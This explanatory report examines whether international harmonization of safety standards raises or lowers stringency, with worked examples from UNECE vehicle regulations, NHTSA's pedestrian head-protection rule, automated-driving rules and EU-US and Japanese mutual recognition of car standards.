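# Does international harmonization of technical safety standards raise or lower stringency?

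## What harmonization and stringency mean, and how to tell which way a standard moved

When countries that crash-test new cars at different speeds agree on a single speed, does the test get harder or easier? The agreed speed can be close to the strictest country's, close to the most lenient country's, or somewhere in between. Governments have faced the same question over how long a company must test a new medicine, how much capital a bank must hold and how much pesticide may remain on food, and they now face it over the tests they require of the most capable AI models.

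Businesses often press for common rules because complying with different ones is costly. According to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) in *Why does international regulatory co-operation matter and what is it?*, a firm that sells in several countries has to find out what each one requires, adapt its production, and prove to each authority separately that it has complied. A common rule cuts those costs however strict it is, so an industry's support for harmonization is a poor guide to whether it wants a strict rule or a weak one.

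### The terms

Stringency is how much a rule demands of a firm or product on a stated scale, such as test speed, months of testing or percent of capital. Some policies have no agreed scale. *Causes and conditions of cross-national policy convergence* (Holzinger and Knill, 2005) gives the example of media regulation, where restricting harmful content competes with freedom of information, and people disagree about which end of the range is the top. Safety rules are easier to rank, because a 50 km/h crash test is clearly harder to pass than the same test at 30 km/h.

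Harmonization means replacing or aligning different national requirements with one agreed text. The OECD notes that the field has no internationally agreed definitions, and Holzinger and Knill use the word only for cases where international law obliges governments to adopt similar policies. The wider sense is more useful here, because most texts that international organisations write become legally binding only when a government puts them into its own law.

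Suppose three countries crash-test cars at 30, 40 and 50 km/h and agree on 40. If 40 is a floor, which European Union lawyers call minimum harmonization, the country at 30 must move up and the country at 50 may stay where it is. If 40 is a uniform rule, which they call maximum harmonization, the country at 30 must still move up, but the country at 50 must come down. According to EUR-Lex, the EU's official legal website, lawmakers often choose a floor so that member states with higher standards can keep them.

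Under mutual recognition, each member keeps its own rules and admits products that another member has approved under different ones, so members don't need to agree on a common text for the product. In the example, a car that passed the 30 km/h test could go on sale in all three countries.

### Two expectations about the direction

The pessimistic expectation is a race to the bottom. Strict rules raise costs, and companies can move or threaten to, so governments loosen their rules to attract or keep business. Their neighbours then face the same threat. *Dynamics of Regulatory Change* (Vogel and Kagan, 2002) traces the idea to American corporate law. A company could take its charter, the document that legally creates it, from any US state and do business in all the others. States therefore competed for chartering revenue by easing their terms, and Delaware, whose rules favoured management most,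 won.

An agreed floor would keep such a race from going below it. But a treaty needs the consent of the governments it binds, and governments can ensure they comply by agreeing to very little. Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, uses the usual name for this, the "slowest boat" phenomenon. If this is the normal case, common texts should settle close to the weakest member's standard.

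David Vogel, a political scientist at Berkeley, argued for the opposite tendency in his 1995 book *Trading Up*. He named it the California effect, after the state's unusually strict car emission limits. Stricter rules spread because firms want access to a large market that demands them. An exporter that has redesigned its product for the strict market would rather make one version than two, so it has a reason to ask its own government for the strict rule as well. The rule may also hurt local rivals that never exported or redesigned their products. Manufacturers then lobby on the same side as environmental and consumer groups.

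Each mechanism works only under certain conditions. Holzinger and Knill separate rules about products from rules about how factories make them. If a government can keep out cars that fail its crash test, it can hold its standard, and exporters have to meet it. Strict rules on factory pollution raise costs only for firms at home, so most scholars expect competition to push those rules down. The California effect also depends on the big market being the strict one. Vogel and Kagan cite a caution from the political scientist Miles Kahler that this may not hold in finance, where a rich country such as the United States may prefer lenient rules and export them. Lazer (2018), in *International Coordination of Regulation*, describes states that set high standards as a barrier to entry rather than out of concern for safety.

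Researchers have tested these ideas statistically across many countries. *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?*, for example, does so for car emissions. Comparing what each member required before and after a particular agreement is a more direct test.

### Four places to look for stringency

Researchers can judge how strict a rule is by the agreed text, the national law that adopts it, how authorities enforce that law, or outcomes such as injuries, bank failures or residues eaten. The results often differ depending on which measure they use.

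National law differs from the agreed text when a government signs and then does little to implement it. In the EU, member states must write directives into their own legislation. If a country fails to do so, the European Commission can take it to the Court of Justice and ask for a fine, according to EUR-Lex. Few other international bodies can do anything comparable, so outside the EU a list of signatories is weak evidence of what national law requires.

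Countries with identical laws can also enforce them differently. The OECD points to Canada and the United States, which set up a joint council to align their regulation and found that friction could persist where the rules matched, because enforcement differed. McLaughlin (2026), writing about American regulation, recommends measuring official activity, legal text and real-world pressure on firms separately, because otherwise each side of a dispute can pick the one number that suits it.

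Compliance may be a poor measure of a standard's effect. For most of their history, Raustiala reports, the international whaling treaties set total catch quotas that roughly matched what the whaling industry wanted to catch. Countries complied almost perfectly, at least by the official figures (the Soviet Union falsified its own), but the quotas changed almost nothing. Speed limits, by contrast, seem to slow drivers on American freeways even though most drivers exceed them. When Montana replaced its daytime limit with a duty to drive reasonably, the share of motorists going faster than 80 miles per hour rose from 2 to 5 percent in the first months, though many of the fast drivers came from out of state. Los Angeles failed for decades to meet federal air quality standards, but the number of days it exceeded the ozone limit fell from as many as 180 a year in the late 1980s to an estimated sixty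 or fewer in 1999.

People care most about outcomes, but outcomes are the hardest to attribute to a rule. Former Soviet states came into full compliance with many environmental treaties after 1991 because their economies collapsed, not because of the treaties. Holzinger and Knill leave outcomes out of their analysis because too many other things affect them. Outcome data are also often missing. According to the OECD's *Regulating for effectiveness* (2025), fewer than half of its member countries build benchmarks and performance indicators into rules when they design them. Texts and national laws are therefore the easiest to compare across countries, and what is known about enforcement and outcomes serves as a check on them.

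### The baseline

Even if the agreed standard is higher than what most members had before, the agreement may not have raised stringency, because the members might have gone at least as far on their own. Governments that face the same problem often adopt similar rules without any agreement, which Holzinger and Knill compare to people opening their umbrellas at the same time in a rainstorm.

The error can be large. Suppose the three countries testing at 30, 40 and 50 km/h would, without an agreement, have moved within five years to 40, 45 and 55, an average of 46.7. A uniform rule of 40 keeps the average where it was on the day of signing, which is 6.7 km/h below where it was heading. If the three were instead in a race to the bottom and would all have ended at 30, the same rule keeps the average 10 km/h higher than it would have been. The agreement and the earlier rules are identical in both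 cases, so a reader can't use them to tell which case applies.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, use this comparison to define the depth of an agreement. An agreement is deep if it obliges governments to act very differently from how they would have acted without it, and shallow if it asks for little change. To show what can go wrong without the comparison, they describe a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals hurts school orchestras. She counts wrong notes at concerts, finds about as many in districts that cut rehearsals as in those that did not, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras with fewer rehearsals had probably switched to easier pieces. Governments choose their treaties in the same way, so a treaty that everyone obeys may ask for little change.

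Nobody can observe what would have happened without the agreement, so Downs and colleagues suggest estimating it from either the rules in force at signing or the earlier trend carried forward. They concede that both estimates are crude. In the example above, a uniform rule of 40 is no change from the rules at signing, but it is a fall in stringency relative to the trend if the countries had been tightening their tests each year. Raustiala prefers natural experiments, in which one place changes its law while similar places do not, as happened with Montana's speed limit, but such cases are rare.

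Rising standards also do not prove that there is no race to the bottom. A government may tighten its rules every few years and still keep them weaker than its citizens want, for fear of harming industry. Vogel and Kagan acknowledge that it is hard to say how much stricter such rules would have been in a less integrated economy. The practical approach is to start with the rules before the agreement, then look for signs of how each member's rules would probably have changed without it, such as draft regulations a ministry had already published, a steady earlier trend, or the rules in a similar country that stayed out.

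### A position index

A simple number can record where a common standard landed between the members:

position index = (common standard − weakest member) ÷ (strictest member − weakest member)

An index of 0 means the common standard equals the weakest member's old rule, and 1 means it equals the strictest member's. If three countries' old rules set speeds of 30, 40 and 50 km/h and the common rule sets 40, the index is (40 − 30) ÷ (50 − 30), or 0.5. How each country's speed changes depends on the kind of agreement, as the table shows for the same invented figures.

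| Arrangement | Weakest member | Middle member | Strictest member | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the agreement | 30 | 40 | 50 | 40 |
| Uniform rule of 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Floor of 40 | 40 | 40 | 50 | 43.3 |
| Mutual recognition, rules on paper | 30 | 40 | 50 | 40 |
| Mutual recognition, if makers choose the easiest test | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

Holzinger and Knill predict the same pattern in general. They expect a uniform rule set by compromise to leave average stringency about where it was, because the increases and decreases cancel out, and a minimum standard to raise it. The second prediction holds only if the strict countries do not lower their rules to the minimum. If the country at 50 drops to 40, the minimum standard gives the same result as the uniform rule. Mutual recognition leaves every national rule unchanged, but a manufacturer can use the 30 km/h test and sell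 everywhere, so the national rules would be a misleading guide to the cars on the road.

The index uses only the weakest and strictest standards, so it is easy to compute but can mislead. A uniform rule of 40 would still score 0.5 if the middle country started at 50 or 30 instead of 40, but it would lower the average from 43.3 to 40 in the first case and raise it from 36.7 to 40 in the second. The index can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. For example, if negotiators agreed on a common speed of 56, which is stricter than any member had, the score would be 1.3. The same formula works where a lower number is stricter, as with limits on pesticide residues. If the weakest member allows 5 milligrams per kilogram, the strictest allows 1 and the common limit is 2, the score is 0.75.

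The score also depends on the scale. Crash energy grows with the square of speed, so the common rule of 40 scores 0.5 on a speed scale and 0.44 on an energy scale. The difference is small, but it is a reason not to give much weight to the second decimal.

Hovi, Sprinz and Underdal (2003), in *The Oslo-Potsdam Solution to Measuring Regime Effectiveness*, defend a score of the same form for environmental treaties. On their score, 0 is the outcome without any agreement and 1 is the best outcome the countries could have reached together. This measures what a treaty achieved better than the position index does, but it is much harder to compute. Oran Young, a scholar of international institutions, objected that game theory often allows several possible outcomes without an agreement, and that experts' guesses about them are unreliable. Hovi and colleagues accept the first point but reply that a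 partial measure can still be the best one available. The position index avoids guessing at hypothetical outcomes by using only rules that existed, but it does not show what caused a standard to move.

Both scores cover one dimension at a time, and most safety standards have several. A crash test, for example, specifies a speed, a type of barrier and a limit on the force to the dummy's chest. Suppose one country tests at 50 km/h with a loose chest limit and another at 40 km/h with a tight one. Neither is the strictest member overall. If the common rule takes the higher speed and the looser limit, it scores 1 on speed and 0 on chest force, and the average of 0.5 depends entirely on the decision to weight the two equally. Researchers do build composite scores. *Measuring Environmental Policy Stringency in OECD Countries*, a working paper covering most OECD members from the 1990s to 2012, combines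 many policies into one index, with the caveat that this simplifies a multidimensional reality. For a single agreement it is safer to report each dimension separately, especially as negotiators can trade one against another. Crash data are needed to determine whether the faster test with the looser chest limit protects people better.

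## Jointly written vehicle safety regulations

Governments have been writing car safety rules together since the 1950s. Many of these rules contain numbers, such as a speed or a distance, so it is often possible to tell how strict the common text is. Governments do this work in Geneva at the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a body of the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). Its members include countries outside Europe, such as China, Japan, South Korea and the United States. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) leads the U.S. delegation. Members work under two treaties, one much more binding than the other.

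### The 1958 Agreement

The older treaty suits countries that use type approval, in which a government authority certifies a vehicle model before the manufacturer may sell it. Each member chooses which UN Regulations to apply. According to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Pedestrian Head Protection* (2024), a member that applies a regulation must adopt the text exactly as written and accept the approvals that other members grant under it. If Germany approves a car under UN Regulation No. 127, on pedestrian protection, every other country that applies No. 127 must admit the car without testing its hood again.

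A UN Regulation is a uniform rule for the countries that apply it. A member that wants a tougher hood test has to stop applying the regulation or regulate something other than approval. The United Kingdom accepts UN approvals, so London's traffic authority instead regulates which trucks may drive in the city. Since 2019, trucks over 12 tonnes have needed a permit, and those with a poor view from the cab must carry extra safety equipment. The city tightened the scheme in 2024, and officials put the cost of complying at about £1,500 a truck, according to *Pedestrian and Cyclist Safety* (2026), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office. The UN Regulation on direct vision from trucks began to apply to new designs in the EU only in January 2026.

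New UN Regulations and amendments need the votes of four-fifths of the members present and voting, up from two-thirds before a revision that took effect in 2017. A single country therefore can't block a text, whether to weaken it, as the slowest-boat argument would predict, or to make it stricter. The EU can block one because it casts the votes of all its member states.

### The 1998 Agreement

The United States never joined the 1958 Agreement. It uses self-certification, under which manufacturers declare that their vehicles comply and NHTSA checks afterwards. In the 1990s the United States, the European Community and Japan led the negotiation of a second treaty that would work with both self-certification and the system used under the 1958 Agreement. The United States was the first to sign it, on 25 June 1998. Members of this treaty, UNECE's *Agreement On Global Technical Regulations For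 Wheeled Vehicles, Equipment And Parts* (1998), produce a global technical regulation, or GTR, in four steps.

1. A member proposes a GTR, either to merge existing rules or to cover something new. Members can put their own national rules on a list of candidates for merging. That takes only a third of the votes, provided the EU, Japan or the United States is among them.
2. A working party of technical experts reviews the existing rules, drafts a text and explains why it rejected the alternatives. For a new subject it also has to weigh feasibility, benefits and cost.
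3. An Executive Committee, on which every member sits, votes. The text passes if no member present and voting objects. An objector has 60 days to explain itself in writing, and if it doesn't, its vote counts as a yes.
4. Every member that voted yes must put the text through its own rulemaking process and try to decide quickly. It may still refuse, giving its reasons. A member that has not decided after a year owes the UN a status report, and another each year after that.

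One objection can block a GTR, but members have little reason to object, so a GTR need not settle near the most lenient member's rules. A lenient government can let a strict text through and then decline to adopt it. A strict government can keep its tougher rules, since the preamble preserves that right for national, regional and subnational authorities, including California. A GTR may also include a lower level of stringency for countries that need one, particularly developing countries. Members may exceed a GTR and are not required to meet it, so it is weaker than a minimum standard.

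Clause 1.1.5 also makes it one of the treaty's purposes to ensure that actions under the treaty "do not promote, or result in, a lowering of these levels" of safety within any member's territory. The clause sets no baseline year or measure of safety. Members that disagree are supposed to consult each other, and if that fails they can ask the Executive Committee to settle the matter. The committee again decides by consensus, so a government accused of lowering its standards could block the ruling. In practice, a strict member's protection is its right to refuse a GTR. The clause covers only a lowering of existing levels, so a government that gives up a planned increase does not obviously break it.

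American policy is more ambitious. In its rulemaking procedures (49 CFR Part 553, Appendix C, reproduced by FindLaw), NHTSA commits to harmonizing by raising US standards "at least to the level of the best practices" abroad. It also promises to seek public comment when a global technical regulation (GTR) is first proposed, when the working party recommends it and again after members establish it. If the US proposes a GTR where an American standard already exists, the proposal must include a comparison of the two.

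### Who drafts the texts, and what carmakers want from them

The experts in the working parties come mostly from transport ministries and approval authorities. The parties also admit observers from industry associations, research organisations and non-governmental groups, who submit papers early in the drafting, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the group that handles automated driving. Carmakers usually take part through their associations, the main one being the International Organization of Motor Vehicle Manufacturers (OICA). Government and industry roles sometimes overlap. Much of the European research behind the pedestrian rules came from a committee whose technical experts could also work for car companies, and its members paid for the research in kind.

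Above all, carmakers want to design a model once. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reported that when the forum took up automated driving, manufacturers feared that a vehicle developed for one market could be shut out of others. Carmakers also take positions on how strict a particular test should be, and they had several occasions to do so with the pedestrian rules.

### Head restraints and stability control

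GTR No. 7, on head restraints, and GTR No. 8, on electronic stability control, date from 2008 and drew on rules that NHTSA had recently written.

A head restraint protects the neck when another car hits from behind, and it works better if it is tall and close to the head. In Europe, UN Regulation No. 17 required 800 mm in front seats when the American standard, dating from the late 1960s, still required about 700 mm. The UN regulation set no limit on the gap between head and restraint. In 2004 NHTSA raised its minimum height to 800 mm and added a maximum gap of 55 mm, and GTR No. 7 contains both figures. If the old American height is the weakest rule, GTR No. 7 scores 1 on the position index for height. The index has no lower end for the gap because other members had no limit, but GTR No. 7 adopted the only limit that existed.

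Stability control brakes individual wheels when a car begins to skid. The United States made it compulsory in a 2007 rule, when no other large market required it. In the test, a machine steers the car sharply one way and then the other at 80 km/h. One second after the steering ends, the car must be rotating at no more than 35 percent of its peak rate, and after 1.75 seconds at no more than 20 percent. The car must also move at least 1.83 metres sideways early in the manoeuvre (1.52 metres for the heaviest vehicles covered), so that a manufacturer can't pass by making the steering sluggish. GTR No. 8 adopted this test. All new light vehicles in the United States had to comply with the US rule by September 2011. The EU required stability control on new models from November 2011 and on every new car from November 2014.

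In both cases the common standard matched the strictest member and the others moved towards it. It is harder to say how much of this the agreement caused, because the technology was already spreading. NHTSA estimates that about 70 percent of American vehicles had stability control when the agency only recommended it to car buyers, and European lawmakers might well have required it without a GTR. The American rules remain in force. In June 2026 the government deleted the reporting requirements left over from the phase-in years of both standards, according to the Federal Register (2026), and NHTSA plans to adapt the stability control standard to cars without a steering wheel.

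### Pedestrian protection

When a car hits a pedestrian, their head often lands on the hood. To simulate this, a laboratory fires an artificial head at the hood and calculates a head injury criterion (HIC) from how abruptly the head slows down. NHTSA associates a HIC of 1000 with an 11 percent risk of severe brain injury and a HIC of 1700 with a 36 percent risk. Soft sheet metal with empty space beneath it produces a lower HIC than a hood that sits just above the engine.

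GTR No. 9, which the Executive Committee established in November 2008, simulates a car hitting a pedestrian at 40 km/h. The headform strikes the hood at 35 km/h because a pedestrian's head hits at slightly less than the car's speed. The head injury criterion (HIC) must stay below 1000 over two-thirds of the hood area and below 1700 over the rest. Another test strikes the bumper with an artificial leg.

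Before 2008, Europe and Japan had similar pedestrian protection rules and the United States had none. The EU's rule, in force since 2005, used the same headform speed as GTR No. 9, with a head injury limit of 1000 over two-thirds of the hood and 2000 over the rest. GTR No. 9 was a little stricter than this rule, which was the strictest any member had in force. But the EU directive also included a second phase, due in 2010, that would have raised the headform speed to 40 km/h and applied the limit of 1000 to the whole hood. In 2009 the EU replaced that phase with limits matching the GTR and, to make up the difference, required brake assist, which applies full braking in an emergency.

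GTR No. 9 raised stringency for everyone compared with the rules in force, but lowered it compared with the EU's published plan. The harmonized text was probably not the only cause of that reduction. The directive had called for a feasibility review from the start, and the review found the second phase too hard to meet, so the EU might have relaxed its plan without the GTR. Still, the strictest member had put a higher level into law and then withdrew it, and clause 1.1.5 did not cover the withdrawal because that level had never applied.

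The text also became looser after adoption. An early amendment excluded more vehicles with short hoods. When the members turned the GTR into UN Regulation No. 127 for use under the 1958 Agreement, they reduced, according to NHTSA, the part of the hood that has to meet the limit of 1000. A further proposed amendment could reduce the tested area again, and NHTSA has declined to support it. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the American carmakers' association, wrote to the agency in July 2022 in favour of the interpretation behind that amendment and met its officials in December. The United States interprets the text more strictly on this point than the countries that apply it, but has not adopted the text itself.

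### The American delay

NHTSA first proposed a pedestrian rule in 1981, which would have limited the force of a bumper on an adult's lower leg at 32 km/h. The agency dropped it ten years later because softer bumpers had not proved practicable. In August 1991 it held a public meeting on a head protection rule, and every manufacturer that responded said the rule would require at least some major redesign. NHTSA shelved that plan too, for reasons that included the cost of redesign, doubts about the benefits, and international harmonization. The prospect of a common standard therefore helped delay U.S. regulation.

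NHTSA then worked on GTR No. 9 for years with Japan and the EU, which sponsored it. The treaty asks members that vote for a text to decide quickly whether to adopt it, but NHTSA published its proposal on 19 September 2024, almost sixteen years after the GTR. The proposed rule would apply the 40 km/h head test to cars, pickups, SUVs and vans up to 4,536 kg, and would leave out the GTR's leg test for now. NHTSA estimates that it would prevent about 67 deaths a year, or about 1 percent of the 6,516 pedestrian deaths on American roads in 2020. Many of the people saved would still be injured. NHTSA puts the cost at roughly $3 to $4 per vehicle, and at $1.1 million for each equivalent life saved, the rule would be cheap.

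The cost is low because most of the work is already done. Models that manufacturers also sell abroad generally have the safer hood, even where the American version faces no such test. This is the California effect without an American rule. It does not extend to vehicles that manufacturers build mainly for American buyers, because they have no foreign regulator to satisfy on those vehicles. Nearly all large pickups and SUVs fall into that group, about 22 percent of sales in 2020. Engineering does not seem to be the obstacle, since neither a 2003 Dodge Ram nor a 2005 Chevrolet Silverado exceeded the proposed limits when NHTSA tested them.

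Safety advocates thought the proposal was too narrow. The group America Walks complained that it did nothing about overly tall front ends or the poor view from the driver's seat, according to Streetsblog USA's *America Walks Urges Support for Stronger Vehicle Safety Standards* (2024). Streetsblog USA's *Federal Plan to Make Cars Safer for Pedestrians* (2024) reports that the consumer advocate Clarence Ditlow, who died in 2016, attributed the long wait to NHTSA's reluctance to act because pedestrian protection "so closely relates to styling."

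NHTSA partly addresses the point about front ends. It measures the test area along the vehicle's surface from the ground up, so the area shifts with the vehicle's height, and it asked for comments on extending the test to the grille of large vehicles, where a child's head would hit. The Department of Transportation accepted the GAO's 2026 recommendation to find a way to measure what drivers can see, but rejected a second recommendation to analyse the risk fully and develop responses. The GAO counted about 9,200 pedestrian and cyclist deaths in 2024, some 65 percent more than in 2010. Larger vehicles, road design, speed and the number of people walking are all possible causes, so the rise can't be attributed to the missing hood rule.

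The proposal has since stalled. Covington (2026), a law firm's review of NHTSA's work in the first half of 2026, lists fourteen final rules that remove obsolete text and several proposals to accommodate driverless cars, but no action on pedestrian head protection. A January 2025 executive order requires agencies to take ten deregulatory actions for every new rule. According to Sidley's *The Department of Transportation’s 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the department's rulemaking agenda, published in July, puts automated vehicles first and gives most other safety work low priority.

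The estimate of 67 lives already accounts for a separate rule requiring cars to brake automatically for pedestrians, but in late November NHTSA proposed delaying that rule's deadline from 2029 to 2031 (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*).

American buyers have a rating instead. In November 2024 NHTSA decided to add pedestrian tests to its consumer ratings. Its *New Car Assessment Program Final Decision Notice* (2024) adopts most of the methods of Euro NCAP, the European ratings programme, including leg tests, so the ratings cover more of the body than the proposed rule. After a postponement of one model year, the first results came out on 18 September 2026, and 102 models from 10 manufacturers passed, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Releases First-Ever Pedestrian Safety Test Results*. Manufacturers can keep selling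 vehicles that fail. NHTSA itself argued against relying on ratings in its 2024 proposal, citing the 70 percent figure for stability control to argue that only a mandatory standard reaches every car.

### Automated driving

On 24 June 2026 the forum adopted its first rules for self-driving cars, GTR No. 26 under the 1998 Agreement and UN Regulation No. 185 under the 1958 Agreement. Canada, China, the EU, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States supported the new framework, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Before the vote the EU already had its own extensive regulation on self-driving cars, while the United States had no federal one.

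Unlike the crash rules, these texts require a manufacturer to run an audited safety management system, test its vehicles in simulation, on tracks and on public roads, record safety data on board, and report on performance after sale. It must also submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk. That system must drive at least as well as a competent human, and other requirements, such as not causing a collision, are just as general. The GTR contains no numerical performance limits, so nobody can calculate a position index for it. Its strictness will depend on what each authority accepts as an adequate safety case.

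That matters most under the 1958 Agreement, where one country's approval opens the others' markets. According to the session reports collected in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the Swiss delegate asked in January whether the requirements on the competence of approval authorities would also cover authorities that receive approvals, and the British delegate replied that they would cover only those that grant them. An importing country will thus depend on another government's judgment of a long technical argument, whereas with a hood test it at least knows that the car met a fixed limit.

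The 1998 Agreement allows members to diverge, and they have started to. China's delegate told the same meeting that her country was basing its national regulation on the GTR draft, with additional and more detailed provisions. The United States is likely to remain less stringent than the common text, at least on paper. NHTSA received more than sixty mostly supportive comments on the draft, but Sidley expects that the agency will almost certainly not copy it into American law. Safety standards there must be specific and objective, and a safety case is neither. Two days after the vote, NHTSA withdrew its own proposal for a voluntary national programme for automated vehicles. Its July agenda does include a plan to develop objective, repeatable tests of how automated cars drive, but this work has not yet led to a proposed rule.

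Carmakers were pleased, and the representative of OICA, their international association, noted that the group had created a basis for certification in a short time. The FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, was more reserved. In its *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), advocacy director Stefano Ammirati called the rules the beginning of an evolving framework and not a validation of the technology. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the drafting group plans at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029.

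## Accepting each other's car standards without changing them

Governments can also accept each other's standards without agreeing on a common text, an approach called mutual recognition. A pickup certified to American standards could then be sold in Paris, and a hatchback with EU approval could be sold in Chicago. The effect on safety depends on how the two sets of rules compare and on which cars manufacturers then export. Carmakers paid for the first attempt to measure the difference in safety.

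### What crash records show about EU and US cars

In the mid-2010s, the EU and the United States were negotiating a broad trade agreement, and carmakers on both sides wanted it to include mutual recognition of car standards. The Alliance of Automobile Manufacturers, an American industry association, sponsored a study of whether EU and US cars protect people equally well. The University of Michigan conducted it with Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden and research centres in France and Britain. *Comparing Motor-Vehicle Crash Risk of EU and US Vehicles* (Flannagan, Bálint and colleagues, 2015) reported the results, and a shorter journal version appeared in 2018.

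The researchers estimated how likely a person was to be seriously hurt in a given kind of crash, once for cars built to EU rules and once for cars built to US rules. "Seriously hurt" meant an injury of at least 3 on the six-point Abbreviated Injury Scale, or death. The researchers then applied both estimates to the same set of crashes, because Americans and Europeans have different kinds of crashes and a direct comparison of injury rates would not have answered the question.

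The American data came from a federal sample of crashes in which a vehicle had to be towed. The European data came from detailed crash investigations in eight countries, including Britain, France and Germany, which the researchers weighted to resemble the EU as a whole. They kept only cars from model year 2003 onward, people aged 13 or over in the front outer seats, and crashes in which somebody was injured. Legal restrictions stopped the partners from sharing the raw European records, so the researchers scored 193,563 candidate models of front and side crashes on the European data and used the one that fitted best.

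Each model is a logistic regression, which treats the logarithm of the odds of serious injury as a weighted sum:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the probability of serious injury, each x is a feature of the crash or the person, and each b is a weight estimated from the data. In frontal crashes, each extra km/h of change in speed raises the odds of serious injury by 7 or 8 percent in both groups of cars. In front and side crashes, going without a seat belt multiplies the odds by about 1.4 in EU cars but 4.5 in US cars. In rollovers, it multiplies them by about 8.5 in EU cars but 2.4 in US cars.

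The researchers tested whether all the models' weights could be the same for EU and US cars, and rejected this for front and side crashes (p = 0.0001) and for rollovers (p = 0.00016). They also calculated the average risk each model predicts for the same crashes. The table gives those averages, and a negative difference means that EU cars are safer.

| Crashes | Risk in US cars | Risk in EU cars | Difference, in percentage points | 95% interval |
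|---|---|---|---|---|
| US front and side | 3.5% | 2.3% | −1.2 | −5.1 to +2.7 |
| EU front and side | 6.5% | 5.2% | −1.3 | −8.4 to +5.9 |
| US rollovers | 7.1% | 12.8% | +5.7 | −6.4 to +17.9 |
| EU rollovers | 6.7% | 10.3% | +3.6 | −5.5 to +12.8 |

The last approach used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data support one hypothesis against another. In front and side crashes, the data supported a small advantage for EU cars more strongly than no difference. In rollovers, they strongly supported an advantage for US cars.

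All four intervals in the table include zero, but the samples are too small to rule out a sizeable safety difference in either direction. If the differences follow a normal distribution, as the researchers assume, the figures imply about a 73 percent chance that EU cars are safer in American front and side crashes and about an 82 percent chance that US cars are safer in American rollovers. For European crashes, the corresponding chances are about 64 and 78 percent.

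To make a case for mutual recognition, industry needs evidence that any difference in risk between EU and US cars is small enough to ignore. Flannagan, Bálint and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing motor-vehicle crash risk of EU and US vehicles*, illustrate this with a range of two percentage points either side of zero. The chance that the true difference falls within that range is 59 percent for American front and side crashes and 17 percent for American rollovers. They say they chose the range arbitrarily and that negotiators would have to set it. Two points is generous, since it is more than half of the 3.5 percent risk in US cars.

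The researchers also can't show that regulation caused the differences. European buyers may choose safer models than the law requires, and the two regions' consumer ratings reward different things. Americans drive more SUVs and pickups, and stability control, which prevents many rollovers, may have been more common in one fleet than the other.

Still, the pattern fits the differences between the rules. American law has requirements for roof strength and for keeping people inside the car in a rollover, and the EU has no equivalent for passenger cars. The EU has a pedestrian test for hoods that the United States lacks. The smaller comparisons in the 2015 report are also mixed. Driver-side mirrors on EU cars seemed to prevent lane-change crashes better, though the evidence came from only two European countries. American headlamps may make pedestrians easier to see, but the interval for that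 estimate includes zero difference. Neither rulebook is stricter on every dimension, so a single index could not rank them.

The study left out injuries to pedestrians and cyclists for lack of data, although the two sets of rules differ most for these groups. It also predates the EU's 2022 requirement that new models have automatic emergency braking and other crash-avoidance equipment, while the American braking rule won't apply before 2029.

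### The EU-US joint statement

The trade negotiations of the 2010s ended without an agreement, but the idea returned in a tariff deal. In the European Commission's *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework* (2025), published on 21 August, the two sides "intend to accept and provide mutual recognition to each other's standards" for automobiles. The statement also lowers American tariffs on most European cars to 15 percent once the EU proposes tariff cuts of its own. It does not require a finding that the cars are equally safe, specify which vehicles the clause covers, or set a deadline.

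Recognition would also join European type approval to American self-certification, so the EU would be accepting companies' own declarations along with American test speeds.

Road safety and environmental groups objected, as did cities including Paris, Brussels and Amsterdam. They pointed out that road deaths had risen in the United States since 2010 while falling in the EU, and that American law did not require the pedestrian protection and crash-avoidance equipment that European law does. The trend in deaths is weak evidence about vehicle rules, because roads, speeds and distances driven also differ. But the requirements do differ, so if the EU accepted American standards, manufacturers could ship a large American pickup to Europe unmodified, with a hood that no regulator has tested for pedestrian impacts. The Commission says the EU will not lower its safety standards. That is hard to reconcile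 with the wording of the joint statement unless recognition ends up covering only requirements the EU judges equivalent.

Some of these trucks already reach European roads through individual vehicle approval, which lets a national authority approve a single imported vehicle without European type approval after checking it against an alternative list of requirements. EU lawmakers meant this for small numbers of vehicles, but importers use it for American pickups such as the Ram. The Commission has been preparing tighter conditions, which safety groups support. In 2026 this led to a dispute with Washington, because the stricter conditions would keep out vehicles that the joint statement seems to welcome.

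The clause remains a statement of intent. Carrying it out in full would require the EU to change its approval law and the United States to change a statute that makes manufacturers certify their vehicles to federal standards. A year after the statement, the United States was still asking the EU to reduce trade barriers linked to its environmental and social rules, according to Tessier (2026), in *Washington accentue la pression sur les règles de l'UE*.

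### Japan admits American cars

Japan moved faster, agreeing in its own 2025 trade deal to accept, without further testing, passenger cars made in the United States and certified to American safety standards. It began doing so on 16 February 2026. Cars built to Japanese rules still have to meet American standards to be sold in the United States.

Japan left its own standards in force, so its written rules are as strict as before. It applies UN Regulations under the 1958 Agreement, including pedestrian protection, but an American-made car can now be sold in Japan without passing that hood test. The effect on the road will probably be small at first because American brands sell few cars there. Japanese companies can use the new route too, and Toyota has announced plans to import models it builds in American factories. If many buyers choose them, Japan's requirements will apply to fewer of the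 cars on its roads.

### How one EU country's approval spreads

Inside the EU, national authorities recognise each other's approvals every day, but they all apply the same rules. Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval regulation extends this to new technology that breaks those rules. Traficom (2026), the Finnish transport agency, describes the procedure:

1. A manufacturer asks one national authority for an exemption and must show that its technology is at least as safe, and as clean, as the current requirements demand.
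2. The authority can grant a provisional approval, which is valid in its own country.
3. Other member states may recognise that approval if they wish.
4. A committee of all the member states votes on approval for the whole EU.
5. If the vote succeeds, the Commission rewrites the rules over about two years so that every manufacturer can use the technology.

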